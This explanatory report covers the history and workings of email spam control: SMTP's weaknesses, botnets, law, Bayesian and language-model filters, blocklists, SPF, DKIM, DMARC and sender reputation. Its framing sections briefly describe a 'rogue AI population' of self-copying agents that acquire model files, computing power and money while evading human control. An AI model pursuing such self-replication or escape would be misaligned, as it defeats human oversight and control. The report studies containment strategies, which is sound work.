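# Email Spam as a Precedent for Living with Rogue AI

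## What is email spam, and how did it become a crisis?

Email spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk to advertise or defraud. It began as an occasional nuisance on research networks, became a business in the 1990s, and by 2010 made up about 88 percent of all email. In the early 2000s, many people who ran or depended on mail systems doubted that email would stay usable. It did, because filters, checks on senders, police action and pressure on payment processors made spam much less disruptive without eliminating it. Spam's long and well-documented history interests people who worry about AI systems escaping human control, because such systems might also prove impossible to remove completely.

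### How a message travels

Email is a push system, meaning that the sender starts the delivery. The sender's mail server looks up which machine accepts mail for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), connects to that machine, and delivers the message. The recipient does not have to request the message, and the receiving server gets no notice of it until another machine, quite possibly an unknown one, connects.

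The two machines follow the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the edition of the standard that was current at the height of the spam problem, gives a worked example. A server at bar.com connects to one at foo.com and gives its name. It then gives Smith's address as the return address, which foo.com accepts. Next, it lists the recipients one at a time. Foo.com accepts Jones and Brown, who have mailboxes there, and refuses Green, who does not. Bar.com then sends the text. Once foo.com confirms receipt, it is responsible for delivering the message.

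The foo.com server has checked only whether the recipients exist. It has not checked that the connecting machine belongs to bar.com, that Smith wrote the message, or that Smith exists. The "From" line that Jones will read is part of the transmitted text, and the protocol does not require it to match the return address. *Email Security*, a Portland State University course page, describes that line as just text the sender types. The connecting machine's numerical internet address is hard to fake, because foo.com's replies have to reach it, and many later defences start from that address.

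Email's designers were building for a small network whose users trusted one another. One of them, Postel (1975), foresaw part of the trouble in *On the Junk Mail Problem*. Postel pointed out that a computer on ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, could not refuse messages from a particular source. It had to read every message to find the ones it needed, so a single malfunctioning machine could tie it up. Postel suggested that each computer count the undesired messages from each source and, above some threshold, tell the network to stop carrying them. Seven years later Postel wrote the original SMTP specification, which left the sender's identity unverified.

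SMTP's failure to verify senders was not purely an oversight. Klensin called SMTP mail "inherently insecure" and conceded that even fairly casual users could forge it, but also thought it "largely misguided" to stop people from entering addresses other than their own, because an assistant may send mail for a manager or want replies to go somewhere else. Both judgements remain in *SMTP* (2025), a revision by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Where email can prove a sender's identity today, it does so through protocols added on top of SMTP.

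### From newsgroup postings to botnets

Unsolicited bulk messages are older than SMTP, the protocol used to send email. In 1978 a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new product line to some 400 ARPANET users, who complained loudly. The word "spam" caught on through a later case, which involved not email but Usenet, a worldwide system of message boards. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married lawyers in Arizona, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in about 6,000 Usenet discussion groups. Furious replies swamped their internet provider, but the posting had cost the couple almost nothing, and they went on to publish a book telling others how to do the same.

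Email offered the same economics and delivered the advertisement to each person individually. Through the late 1990s, vendors sold programs that gathered addresses from web pages and newsgroups and mailed the same text to all of them under a forged return address. SMTP has a command, EXPN, for requesting the members of a mailing list from a server, and Klensin noted that spammers were increasingly using it to harvest addresses.

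Spammers relied on open relays to deliver their mail. An open relay is a mail server that accepts messages from anybody and passes them on towards their destinations. Administrators had once left relays open as a courtesy. A spammer on a slow telephone line could send an open relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would deliver it to all of them. The mail would reach the recipients' servers from the relay's address instead of the spammer's. This loophole eventually narrowed. Klensin wrote in 2008 that some sites had limited relaying to known sources, and the IETF wrote in the 2025 revision that most had.

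As relays closed, spammers turned to other people's home and office computers to send their mail. In 2003 the Sobig worm, a program that spread through email attachments, installed software on infected PCs that let outsiders route mail through them. Botnets followed, which are networks of infected computers that one operator commands remotely. The computer's owner usually doesn't notice the infection. The malicious program collects a message template and a batch of addresses from the operator's command server, then connects directly to the recipients' mail servers to deliver the spam.

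For spammers, infected computers were better than open relays in almost every respect. The owners of the infected computers paid for the electricity and the connection. The mail came from thousands of scattered addresses, many belonging to ordinary households with no record of abuse, so blocking any one of them achieved little. In *Save the Mails* (February 2004), the technology columnist Steve Gillmor was already repeating an estimate that two-thirds of spam came through virus and worm infections. Brunton's 2013 history, *Spam*, treats 2003 as the turning point, after which spammers responded to software filters and new laws by building automated networks across the globe.

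The share of spam in all mail rose accordingly. Brunton quotes an early study of filtering in which 45 of one user's 222 messages were junk, about a fifth. In January 2004 the filtering company Brightmail put the figure at around 60 percent of the mail it handled, and the worldwide share in 2010 was about 88 percent. These numbers show the trend only roughly, since they come from one inbox, one company's customers and global traffic. The last increase was also larger than the percentages suggest, because a mail server handles one and a half spam messages for every wanted one at 60 percent and more than seven at 88 percent.

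### What the law changed

The best-known legal response is the US CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in December 2003. It allowed unsolicited commercial email but banned false sender information and misleading subject lines, and it required every commercial message to include a postal address and a working way to opt out. A company that met those conditions could email strangers until they objected. The European Union had taken the opposite approach in 2002, telling member states to require prior consent for most marketing email to individuals. The US Act also overrode most stricter state laws, and it allowed public authorities and internet providers, but not ordinary recipients, to sue under it.

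The CAN-SPAM Act gave law-abiding marketers a clear rule and gave prosecutors and providers grounds to pursue spammers they could identify. It had little effect on spammers who forged every address, sent through hijacked computers and lived in another country. When the law was less than a month old, Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* (2004) was already reporting judgments that it had failed, along with Brightmail's finding that spam had risen from 58 percent of email in December to around 60 percent. A two-point rise in one month is weak evidence that the law failed. The rise to 88 percent over the next six years is better evidence that it did not stop spam, though it doesn't show how much spam there would have been without the Act.

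### Fear for email, and a prediction

Part of the fear was about the sheer volume of spam, because when most of an inbox is junk, people miss messages that matter or stop looking. In that same column, Gillmor admitted that he was avoiding email software more and more and getting news through other channels.

Mail administrators also worried that defences against spam would damage email itself. People could rely on email for anything important because mail servers traditionally either delivered a message or returned it with a notice of failure. Klensin acknowledged in 2008 that this tradition might no longer be practical, since many operators had found that unwanted bulk mail "vastly exceeds" the wanted kind. Some had begun to discard suspicious messages without telling anyone. Klensin called this extremely dangerous, because a sender who hears nothing assumes that the message arrived, and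 careless use of the practice could destroy confidence in the whole system. Rejecting mail outright was also risky, because although every site may reject whatever it likes, email no longer lets anyone reach anyone else if enough sites reject freely.

Others were optimistic, most famously Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004, as CBS News' *Gates* reported. He had three methods in mind. The sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could manage, or the sender's computer might have to work through a calculation that was trivial for a few messages but impractical for millions. Gates expected the third method to win in the long run. Recipients would set a sum of money that strangers had to put at risk, and would collect it if the message was unwanted. All three methods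 were meant to change what Canter and Siegel had exploited, the fact that sending one more message costs almost nothing.

Two years later CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quoted a security executive who said that anyone could refute Gates by opening an inbox. No such payment scheme came into general use. But when asked about the forecast in 2004, a Microsoft spokesman had told Datamation that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and become almost an afterthought, a much weaker claim than a world without spam. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* likewise concluded that whether Gates was wrong depended on what "solved" meant, because spam still consumed enormous bandwidth and storage but people with modern filters noticed far less of it.

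### Eradication, suppression and endemic level

Public health experts have worked on that ambiguity for decades, and their terms are more careful. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives the definitions agreed on at a 1997 scientific workshop. Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide, after which control measures can stop. Dowdle's example is smallpox. Elimination also means zero, but only in one region, and the measures have to continue because the disease can return from outside. Control, the least ambitious of the three, means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and keeping it there through continued effort.

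Suppression here means holding a threat at a low level through control that must continue. The word is familiar from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Report 9*, a 2020 modelling study from Imperial College London, described suppression as reversing the growth of an epidemic, bringing cases down to low levels and keeping them there indefinitely. The study contrasted this with mitigation, which only slows the spread. The weakness of suppression is that the measures must stay in place. *COVID-19*, Imperial's summary of the same work, predicted that cases would rise again once governments relaxed them.

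In this report, the endemic level is the level at which a suppressed threat persists under continuing control. *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines the term more broadly as the amount of a disease usually present in a community, whether or not anyone is fighting it. The textbook adds that this is the observed level and not necessarily the desired one, which may be zero. Calling a level endemic therefore does not mean that it is acceptable.

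Eradication is rare, even when everyone wants it. Dowdle reports that an international task force reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases in 1993 and judged six of them eradicable. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) restates the usual criteria: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a test accurate enough to find the remaining cases, and no reservoir outside humans from which the disease could return. Eradication also requires money and political cooperation. Spam does poorly on the reservoir criterion because anyone with a computer and something to sell can start it again. By these definitions, Gates promised to eradicate spam, while the spokesman promised to suppress it, which is what happened.

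### The question

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run, and may copy themselves, outside any human's control. To sustain itself, it would need to obtain the files that make up the model, install them on new machines, acquire money or computing power, and keep hold of those machines while evading human control. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests for these abilities in its work on self-replication.

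If a population of rogue AIs became established, governments and companies would have to decide whether to pursue every copy or settle for limiting their number and the harm they do, which would take continuing effort. The question is how far the experience with spam supports the second option.

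## How does a filter tell spam from wanted mail?

A content filter is a program that examines each incoming message, estimates how likely it is to be spam, and sorts it accordingly. It is the spam control that email users are most likely to notice.

The obvious way to build a filter is to write rules, such as sending every message that contains the word "click" to the junk folder. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) tried this rule on a personal collection of mail. It caught 79.7 percent of the spam, but also 1.2 percent of the wanted messages. Graham spent about six months writing such filters and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to recognise, and that stricter rules caught more wanted mail. Most suspicious words have innocent uses. In Microsoft's *Interview with Yahoo spam chief*, a user asks why messages with the word "lottery" don't go straight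 to the spam folder, and Yahoo's Mark Risher offers the counterexample "Campus housing lottery this Friday". A filter that junked that message would produce a false positive, which is a legitimate message wrongly treated as spam.

Statistical filters replace most of the hand-written rules with evidence from past mail, which shows how much each word should count.

### From labelled mail to a decision

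*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described one of the first statistical spam filters. People first sorted old mail into spam and wanted messages. A program then broke each message into features. Most were single words, but Sahami and colleagues added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as whether the message had an attachment, arrived at night or came from a university address. The program kept the 500 features that best separated spam from wanted mail and recorded how often each one appeared in each group.

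When a new message arrives, the filter looks up its features and combines their frequencies into a score, usually a probability that the message is spam. If the score is below a threshold, the message goes to the inbox. If it is above, the message goes to the junk folder, or the server may refuse it during the SMTP exchange, which lets the sender find out that it wasn't delivered.

Adding phrases and other properties made the filter more accurate on 251 test messages. Using only words, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk and misfiled 6.6 percent of the wanted mail. With the added features, it caught 98.3 percent of the junk and misfiled none of the wanted mail.

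A filter can also remove a message after it reaches the inbox. Microsoft (2026) calls its removal of delivered messages an "increasingly critical backstop". In 2003, Graham argued for late filtering because by the time someone checks their mail, thousands of other people have probably seen the same spam.

### Bayes' rule, with an example

Both Sahami and Graham combined the features with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a message is spam divided by the probability that it isn't. For each word in the message:

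new odds = old odds × (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of wanted mail containing it)

Suppose the filter starts from even odds, 1 to 1, and the message contains two informative words. One appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of wanted mail, so its ratio is 20. The other appears in 2 percent of spam and 10 percent of wanted mail, so its ratio is 0.2. The calculation is:

1 × 20 × 0.2 = 4

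The odds are now 4 to 1 that the message is spam, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. If the threshold is 0.99, the filter junks only messages with odds above 99 to 1, so it delivers this one. One more word with a ratio of 25 would raise the odds to 100 to 1 and send the message to the junk folder.

The result also depends on the starting odds. In 2010 there were more than seven spam messages for every wanted one, and with those starting odds the same two words give odds of about 29 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. The filter would still deliver the message. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) explained that he assumed even odds anyway because the share of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that an average was useless.

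Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the words occur independently within each kind of mail, and they don't. An advertisement that mentions "refinance" will probably also mention "mortgage". If each word has a ratio of 20 and the two always appear together, the second adds no information, but the filter multiplies the odds by 400 instead of 20. Statisticians call the method "naive" Bayes because it assumes independence. It tends to produce scores that are too extreme, and Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their filter's probabilities were very accurate. A filter can still work well with inaccurate probabilities, as long as spam reliably scores higher than wanted mail.

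Graham's version learned from about 4,000 messages of each kind and scored a new message on its 15 most informative words. One real spam contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99, but also "shortest" and "mandatory", at about 0.05. The combined score was 0.9027, just above Graham's threshold of 0.9. The filter also picked up clues that a person writing rules would probably have missed. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The name of the programming language Lisp appeared often in Graham's wanted mail and never in the spam, so a message containing it was very likely to get through.

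### Why the threshold is high

A filter may deliver a message that is 80 percent likely to be spam, because a missed spam message takes a second to delete, while a lost wanted message might be a job offer or a hospital appointment. The threshold reflects how much worse it is to lose a wanted message than to deliver a spam one. To minimise total harm, a filter should junk a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed the harm of losing a wanted message divided by the harm of delivering a spam one. A threshold of 0.99 therefore treats one lost message as being as bad as 99 delivered spams. Sahami and colleagues set theirs at 0.999, which raises the ratio to 999. Graham's threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of only nine, close to his view that for most users losing mail is about ten times as bad as receiving spam. However, his filter also protected wanted mail in other ways, such as counting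 every appearance of a word in wanted mail twice.

Small error rates also add up. A provider that handles 10 million wanted messages with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent misfiles 10,000 of them as spam. At that rate, someone who gets 30 wanted messages a day would lose about 11 a year and might not find out. Graham pointed out that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop looking through their junk folders.

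The early filters were useful but made too many mistakes for a large provider. Sahami and colleagues tested theirs on the user from the previous section, who received 45 junk messages out of 222. Trained on that person's mail from the previous year, the filter caught 36 of the 45 and misfiled 3 of the 177 wanted messages. One was a forwarded spam that began "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news items about hype in the web search industry. The researchers concluded that the user had lost nothing important and that the system was practical. But 3 in 177 is 1.7 percent, and at that rate a filter would misfile about 170,000 of every 10 million wanted messages. By January 2003 Graham had counted five false positives in about 7,740 wanted messages, or 0.06 percent, including a note from someone in Egypt typed all in capitals. He considered the sample too small to trust.

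Gmail also put delivery first when its spam filter failed on 24 January 2026. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary fault set off a flood of automatic retries that overloaded the spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail kept delivering messages, some of them several minutes late, and put a warning banner on those it had not scanned.

### How spammers responded

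Unlike most text that people sort, spam changes in response to the sorting. Graham warned in 2003 that a spam filter faces "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter". Over the next few years, spammers tried misspelling words, padding their messages and replacing text with pictures.

Misspelling a word can get it past a simple rule that looks for the exact word, but it worked badly against Graham's filter. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that the filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Legitimate senders sometimes mention the drug but hardly ever spell it with a digit, so the misspelling was stronger evidence of spam than the word itself. Graham noted that the gap would be smaller for most people, who don't write about spam. A new misspelling could help a spammer only until the filter had learned it. According to a review by Bhowmick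 and Hazarika (2016), *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, retraining kept forcing spammers to abandon one disguise for another.

Padding was a more serious threat. Spammers added random dictionary words or passages from books and news stories, hoping that innocent words would outweigh the suspicious ones. Graham thought this hopeless, because a spammer could not know which words were typical of a particular person's mail. But Bhowmick and Hazarika describe a later test in which random words weakened SpamBayes, a popular filter based on Graham's ideas, though they had little effect on another filter, CRM114. Words common in legitimate mail did even more damage to SpamBayes. Frequent retraining helped, but a filter that trains on padded spam, even spam it has caught, starts to treat the innocent words as signs of spam and misfiles more wanted mail.

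Image spam put the sales pitch in a picture, where text-only filters could not read it. Filter makers added software that recognises letters in images and stored digital signatures of pictures they had already seen. Spammers then distorted the lettering and made small changes to each copy, which led researchers to try recognising spam images by their visual properties.

Graham was most concerned about messages containing only a friendly line of plain text and a link. Such messages made up most of the 0.3 percent of spam that his filter missed in 2003. Spammers could have gone further and rewritten their whole pitch in neutral language, but Graham thought that doing so automatically "would take AI", which is now easy to get.

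None of these tricks defeated statistical filtering, but together they meant that every filter had to be updated continually with recent, correctly labelled mail.

### User reports and fake votes

Graham wanted each person to have a filter trained on their own mail, with one button for deleting ordinary messages and another for deleting spam. If every filter was different, a spammer could not perfect a message by testing it on their own copy of the filter. A company already offered to run bulk mailers' messages through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, to see whether they would pass.

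Large webmail providers pooled the same labels, so one person's report could help protect everyone else. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls this feedback "key" to Gmail's filtering, which also uses the sending address, the domain and whether a bulk sender has proved its identity. Pooling gives a provider far more examples than any one inbox could, but it also gives spammers a single large target and lets one user's careless click affect other people's mail.

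People often click the spam button carelessly. In a 2009 discussion among network operators, one complained that customers pressed it more often than the delete button, then protested when the company's emails stopped arriving and asked for discounts on sales they had missed. Shein (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, suggested ignoring a report until a second customer complained about the same sender.

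Some mail has no correct label. A newsletter may be welcome to one subscriber and a nuisance to another who has forgotten signing up. *Shades of Gray*, a study of such ambiguous mail, cites a 2010 survey in which 57 percent of people who had opened spam said they did so deliberately, because they weren't sure what it was. Political fundraising mail is ambiguous in the same way, and its senders are more powerful. Kumaran wrote partly to answer questions from groups "across the political spectrum" about how Gmail classified their mail. *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (Campbell, August 2026) reports on an exemption for verified campaigns.

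Spammers also learned to supply false labels. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found what they called a vote gaming attack, in which spammers used other people's compromised accounts to mark incoming spam as "not spam". The false votes made the filter less accurate, so the machines that had sent the spam could keep sending for longer. Using clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike, the researchers detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. After that, a provider that used votes to classify messages also had to judge whether the voting accounts could be trusted.

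### Neural and language-model filters

A naive Bayes filter ignores the order of words and considers each one separately. A neural network, a program that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to fit its training examples, can learn what combinations and sequences of words mean. It still produces a score, and someone has to choose a threshold.

Gmail had a neural-network filter by July 2015. TechRadar's *Google blocked 100m spam Gmail messages using AI* later reported that newer models were stopping an additional 100 million spam messages a day. In 2024 Google added a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, trained on spam, malicious software and phishing (messages that impersonate someone to steal passwords or money). Wen's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) credited this model with blocking 20 percent more spam than before and reviewing 1,000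 times more user reports each day.

These figures are hard to interpret. Google said in 2022 that it already blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malicious software, so it could not have gone on to block 20 percent more of the same mail. The 20 percent must refer to something narrower, or to a larger volume of spam. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* now puts the number of blocked spam emails at nearly 10 million a minute, again without a false positive rate. Without that rate, the figures don't show how well the filter tells spam from wanted mail, because a filter that blocked every message would also stop all spam.

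Researchers outside the companies have measured both kinds of error. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared three language models on public collections of email. They trained BERT, a small model, on about 26,000 labelled messages. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both general-purpose models, only an instruction to estimate the probability of phishing. They first set each threshold in the usual way, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1 percent, then reset it with a stricter method designed to keep to that limit.

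| Model | Spam caught | False positives | Spam caught, stricter method | False positives, stricter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on email | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructed | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The general-purpose models missed much more spam under the stricter limit because their scores were coarse. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, so raising the threshold by one step let through a large block of spam. BERT used more than a thousand values, which allowed much finer adjustment.

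BERT's advantage may partly reflect how the test mail was assembled. Much of it dates from the early 2000s, and the spam and wanted messages often came from different collections. A simple program could identify a message's collection 97.7 percent of the time, so BERT may have learned to recognise the collections as well as the spam. The two general-purpose models were also well behind the best available by the time the study appeared. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested the same two models on other English mail and measured false positive rates of 2.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10.0 percent for GPT-4o. On Bangla mail, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose to 30.6 percent. Because the same model's results can differ this much, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how a filter will perform on someone else's mail.

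Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when the target is rare. Bista and colleagues calculated that if only 2 percent of messages were phishing, BERT with the usual threshold would flag about 83 wanted messages in every 10,000 emails. These would make up nearly 30 percent of everything it flagged.

Commercial filters, which combine the text with many other signals, do better. In May 2026, the testing company Virus Bulletin sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 wanted ones through 11 filters (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*). Nine commercial products caught between 99.4 and 99.99 percent of the spam and marked none of the wanted messages as spam. The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 68 percent of the spam and misfiled 3.3 percent of the wanted messages. Virus Bulletin's scoring follows the usual view that misfiling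 a wanted message is worse than missing spam. With this mix of mail, one misfiled message lowered a product's score about as much as 400 missed spam messages.

The results probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is, because makers could keep their scores private and did so for half of the products tested. The sample of wanted mail was also small. A filter that mistook none of the 1,177 messages for spam could still have a true error rate of about 0.25 percent on wanted mail, or 25,000 mistakes in 10 million messages. Coro, one of the nine products, had a rate of 0.38 percent in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), published the previous December.

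The messages that Răileanu and Luca singled out as hard to catch resembled the short, bland spam that worried Graham. One attacker put a false warning about a Danish web address inside a genuine notification from Jira, a popular program for managing work requests, so the message came from a reputable company's servers in a familiar format. Another apparently took over a business's Microsoft 365 account and sent a brief, ordinary-looking request to process a purchase order, with the harmful link inside an attached Word document. Microsoft's filter rated that message unlikely to be spam.

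## How do mail systems judge the sender?

A mail system can start checking the sender as soon as another machine connects, before the text that a content filter needs has arrived. These checks also take far less computing power than content filtering. In 2011 Yahoo rejected about 80 percent of its incoming mail based only on the connecting machine's address.

In the delivery described in the first section, a machine that calls itself bar.com connects to foo.com with a message for Jones. Foo.com first looks up the machine's internet address on a blocklist, a shared list of addresses or domains that receiving systems distrust or refuse mail from. If the address is not listed, foo.com checks whether bar.com authorised the message, and then considers the record of earlier mail from the same source.

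### Looking up the address

The connecting address is hard to fake because foo.com's replies have to reach it. Before any mail is sent, foo.com answers the connection request with an unpredictable number. The connection opens only if the machine acknowledges that number, but nothing in this exchange checks the "From" line.

A genuine IP address identifies only the machine that connected. If that machine belongs to a botnet, the address leads to the owner of an infected computer, not to the spammer. This does not help the police, but it is enough for the receiving system to refuse the mail.

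The best-known publisher of blocklists is Spamhaus, an organisation that has tracked spammers since 1998. Mail servers consult blocklists through the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that normally turns names such as bar.com into numerical addresses. To check a connecting address such as 203.0.113.7, foo.com reverses the order of the numbers, adds the blocklist's domain, and looks up the resulting name, 7.113.0.203.blocklist.example. If the directory has an entry under that name, the address is on the list. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, and foo.com can refuse the mail before receiving any of its text.

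Blocklist operators get much of their evidence from spam traps, which are email addresses that no person uses. Any bulk mail that reaches these addresses is almost certainly unsolicited. About 90 percent of infected machines were on a blocklist within a day, but a machine can send a lot of spam in that time, and the other 10 percent stayed off blocklists for longer.

Conflicting measurements of spam from November 2008 give some idea of how much blocklists were stopping. Network companies had just cut off a firm that hosted the command servers of several botnets, and observers reported that spam had fallen by anything from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put the fall in attempted deliveries at about 60 percent. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of what the botnets sent, so losing the botnets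 made little difference there. Spamhaus was praising its own product, but Yahoo's figure of 80 percent makes the explanation plausible.

### Changing addresses and shared addresses

Blocklists work best when an IP address belongs to one machine for a long time, but many home addresses don't. An internet provider may assign an address to a household for a few days and then give it to another customer. If a computer in the first household is infected and sending spam, it gets a new address with no record, and an innocent household gets the blocklisted one.

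Spamhaus' Exploits Block List (XBL) covers individual addresses that show signs of infection. Its Policy Block List (PBL) covers whole ranges of addresses, mostly home connections, that should never deliver mail directly to other people's servers. An address can be on the PBL without ever having sent spam, so the listing still applies when the address passes to another customer. Large receivers have similar rules. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Outlook.com may refuse connections from changing addresses. Yahoo's *FAQs* advise senders to publish a reverse DNS record, which links a numerical address back to a name, because a mail server without one can look like a home computer.

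Internet providers can also stop spam before it leaves their networks. Mail servers accept deliveries from one another on a numbered channel called port 25. Most households don't need it, because their mail programs log in to a provider's server and send messages through it on a different port. Many internet providers therefore block outgoing port 25 traffic from home connections. An infected computer behind such a block cannot deliver mail directly to foo.com's server, whatever its address. The block mainly protects people on other networks, but it also helps keep the provider's own addresses off blocklists. The few customers who want to run a mail server at home have to ask for an exemption or rent a machine elsewhere.

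Spammers also opened or stole accounts at the large webmail companies and sent mail through them. A blocklist is almost useless against this mail because it leaves through the company's own servers, and a receiver that blocked those servers would lose an enormous amount of wanted mail. Smaller mailing services pose the same problem when their customers share an IP address. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, what one sender does with a shared address affects the reputation of everyone else who uses it.

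Only the company that runs the accounts can deal with this properly. Its main tool is a sending limit, which caps how many messages each account can send in a given period. If the limit is 500 messages a day, a spammer needs 20,000 accounts to send 10 million in a day. The limit also reduces the damage from any one stolen password. Ordinary users rarely notice it, because hardly anyone sends 500 messages in a day.

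### SPF

A clear connecting address doesn't establish whether the machine has anything to do with bar.com. Three standards help foo.com check this. All three add to SMTP and rely on DNS records.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. When foo.com receives a message with a return address at bar.com, it fetches bar.com's list and checks whether the connecting IP address is on it.

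An SPF pass means that bar.com's owner allows that machine to send mail with a bar.com return address. SPF doesn't check the "From" line, which may name a different domain. A spammer can use their own domain in the return address, pass SPF, and write the name of Jones's bank in the "From" line.

Honest mail can also fail. If Jones has an old account that forwards everything to foo.com, the forwarding server connects from its own address, which isn't on bar.com's list. Mail can also fail because of mistakes in the list, such as when a company leaves out the addresses of an outside service that sends its newsletters. A list that needs more than 10 further DNS lookups may fail altogether, according to Microsoft's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders* (April 2025). An owner can also mistakenly authorise addresses that strangers can use.

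*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a large study of SPF configuration errors, cites earlier surveys of the million most popular websites that found SPF records for 47 percent and 54.1 percent of domains. Because so many domains lacked one, a receiver could not simply refuse all mail that didn't pass an SPF check.

### DKIM

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) attaches a digital signature to the message itself. Bar.com holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key in the DNS. Its server uses the secret key to compute a signature from the text and some header lines, such as "From" and "Subject". It then adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the message. Foo.com fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature against the message. Publishing this key is safe because it cannot be used to produce signatures.

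A DKIM pass proves that someone with the signing domain's secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The check doesn't depend on the message's route, so DKIM usually survives the forwarding that breaks SPF. But editing the message can make the check fail, and many mailing lists cause this by adding unsubscribe instructions to the bottom of each message.

Senders can sign a message with any domain they control, even if it isn't the one in the "From" line, according to Word to the Wise, an email consultancy. The signature also covers only the message, not its delivery. If a spammer gets a respectable company's server to sign one message, they can send exact copies to millions of people, and every copy will pass the signature check.

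### DMARC

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) connects these checks to the "From" line. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. This match is called alignment, and a subdomain such as news.bar.com normally counts as matching bar.com. The spammer who passed SPF with their own return address but put the bank's domain in the "From" line would fail DMARC, because the two domains differ.

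The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. The owner can request no special treatment ("none"), ask receivers to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder ("quarantine"), or ask them to refuse it ("reject"). Receivers can send the owner reports on mail that uses the domain, so a company can begin with "none", find its own misconfigured servers, and then move to a stricter policy.

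Yahoo skipped most of that caution in the spring of 2014, when attackers were sending large numbers of messages with forged Yahoo addresses. It switched to a strict policy without notice, and AOL did the same later the same month. *Global mailbox providers deploying DMARC to protect users* (2015) quotes a Yahoo executive who wrote that "overnight, the bad guys … were nearly stopped in their tracks". The article comes from dmarc.org, which promotes the standard, and neither it nor the executive gives a figure for the effect.

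The side effects appeared just as quickly. When a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, the list's server kept the user's Yahoo address in the "From" line of the copies it sent to members. The server wasn't on Yahoo's SPF list, and any added footer broke the DKIM signature, so receivers that followed Yahoo's policy refused the copies. *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015) acknowledges that the change hurt a small percentage of users and caused trouble for list operators and mailing companies. Yahoo gave four weeks' notice before applying the policy to two more of its domains in November 2015. Many lists now avoid this problem by putting their own address in the "From" line. Microsoft recommends another remedy, Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which each forwarding server records the results of the checks made before it handled the message.

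DMARC does little more than stop people from using bar.com's exact name without permission. A spammer can register bar-billing.com, publish an SPF list, sign every message and adopt the strictest DMARC policy. All the checks will pass, because the mail does come from bar-billing.com. They also pass when a spammer takes over a genuine account. A critic of Yahoo's decision argued on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, that it would do nothing about Yahoo's largest abuse problem, spam from hijacked Yahoo accounts, which Yahoo's servers had long marked as authentic.

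### Reputation

Foo.com uses authentication to identify the domain responsible for a message. To decide whether to trust that domain, it then uses sender reputation, a running estimate of how trustworthy a sender is, based on its past behaviour.

Providers keep their formulas secret, but Bayes' rule from the previous section shows how reputation can change a verdict. The example there started with even odds and ended with odds of 4 to 1 that the message was spam. A filter could instead base its starting odds on the sender's record. If one in 100 earlier messages from the domain was spam, the same words would give odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4 percent, and the message would go to the inbox. If 99 in 100 were spam, the odds would be 396 to 1, or more than 99.7 percent, and the message would go to the junk folder.

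Yahoo considers, among other things, the separate reputations of the sender's IP address, the network that address belongs to, the domain and the web links in the message. User complaints can lower a sender's standing even after years of good behaviour. Yahoo says it combines reputation with other warning signs, such as disguised links, and doesn't usually send mail to the spam folder for poor reputation alone.

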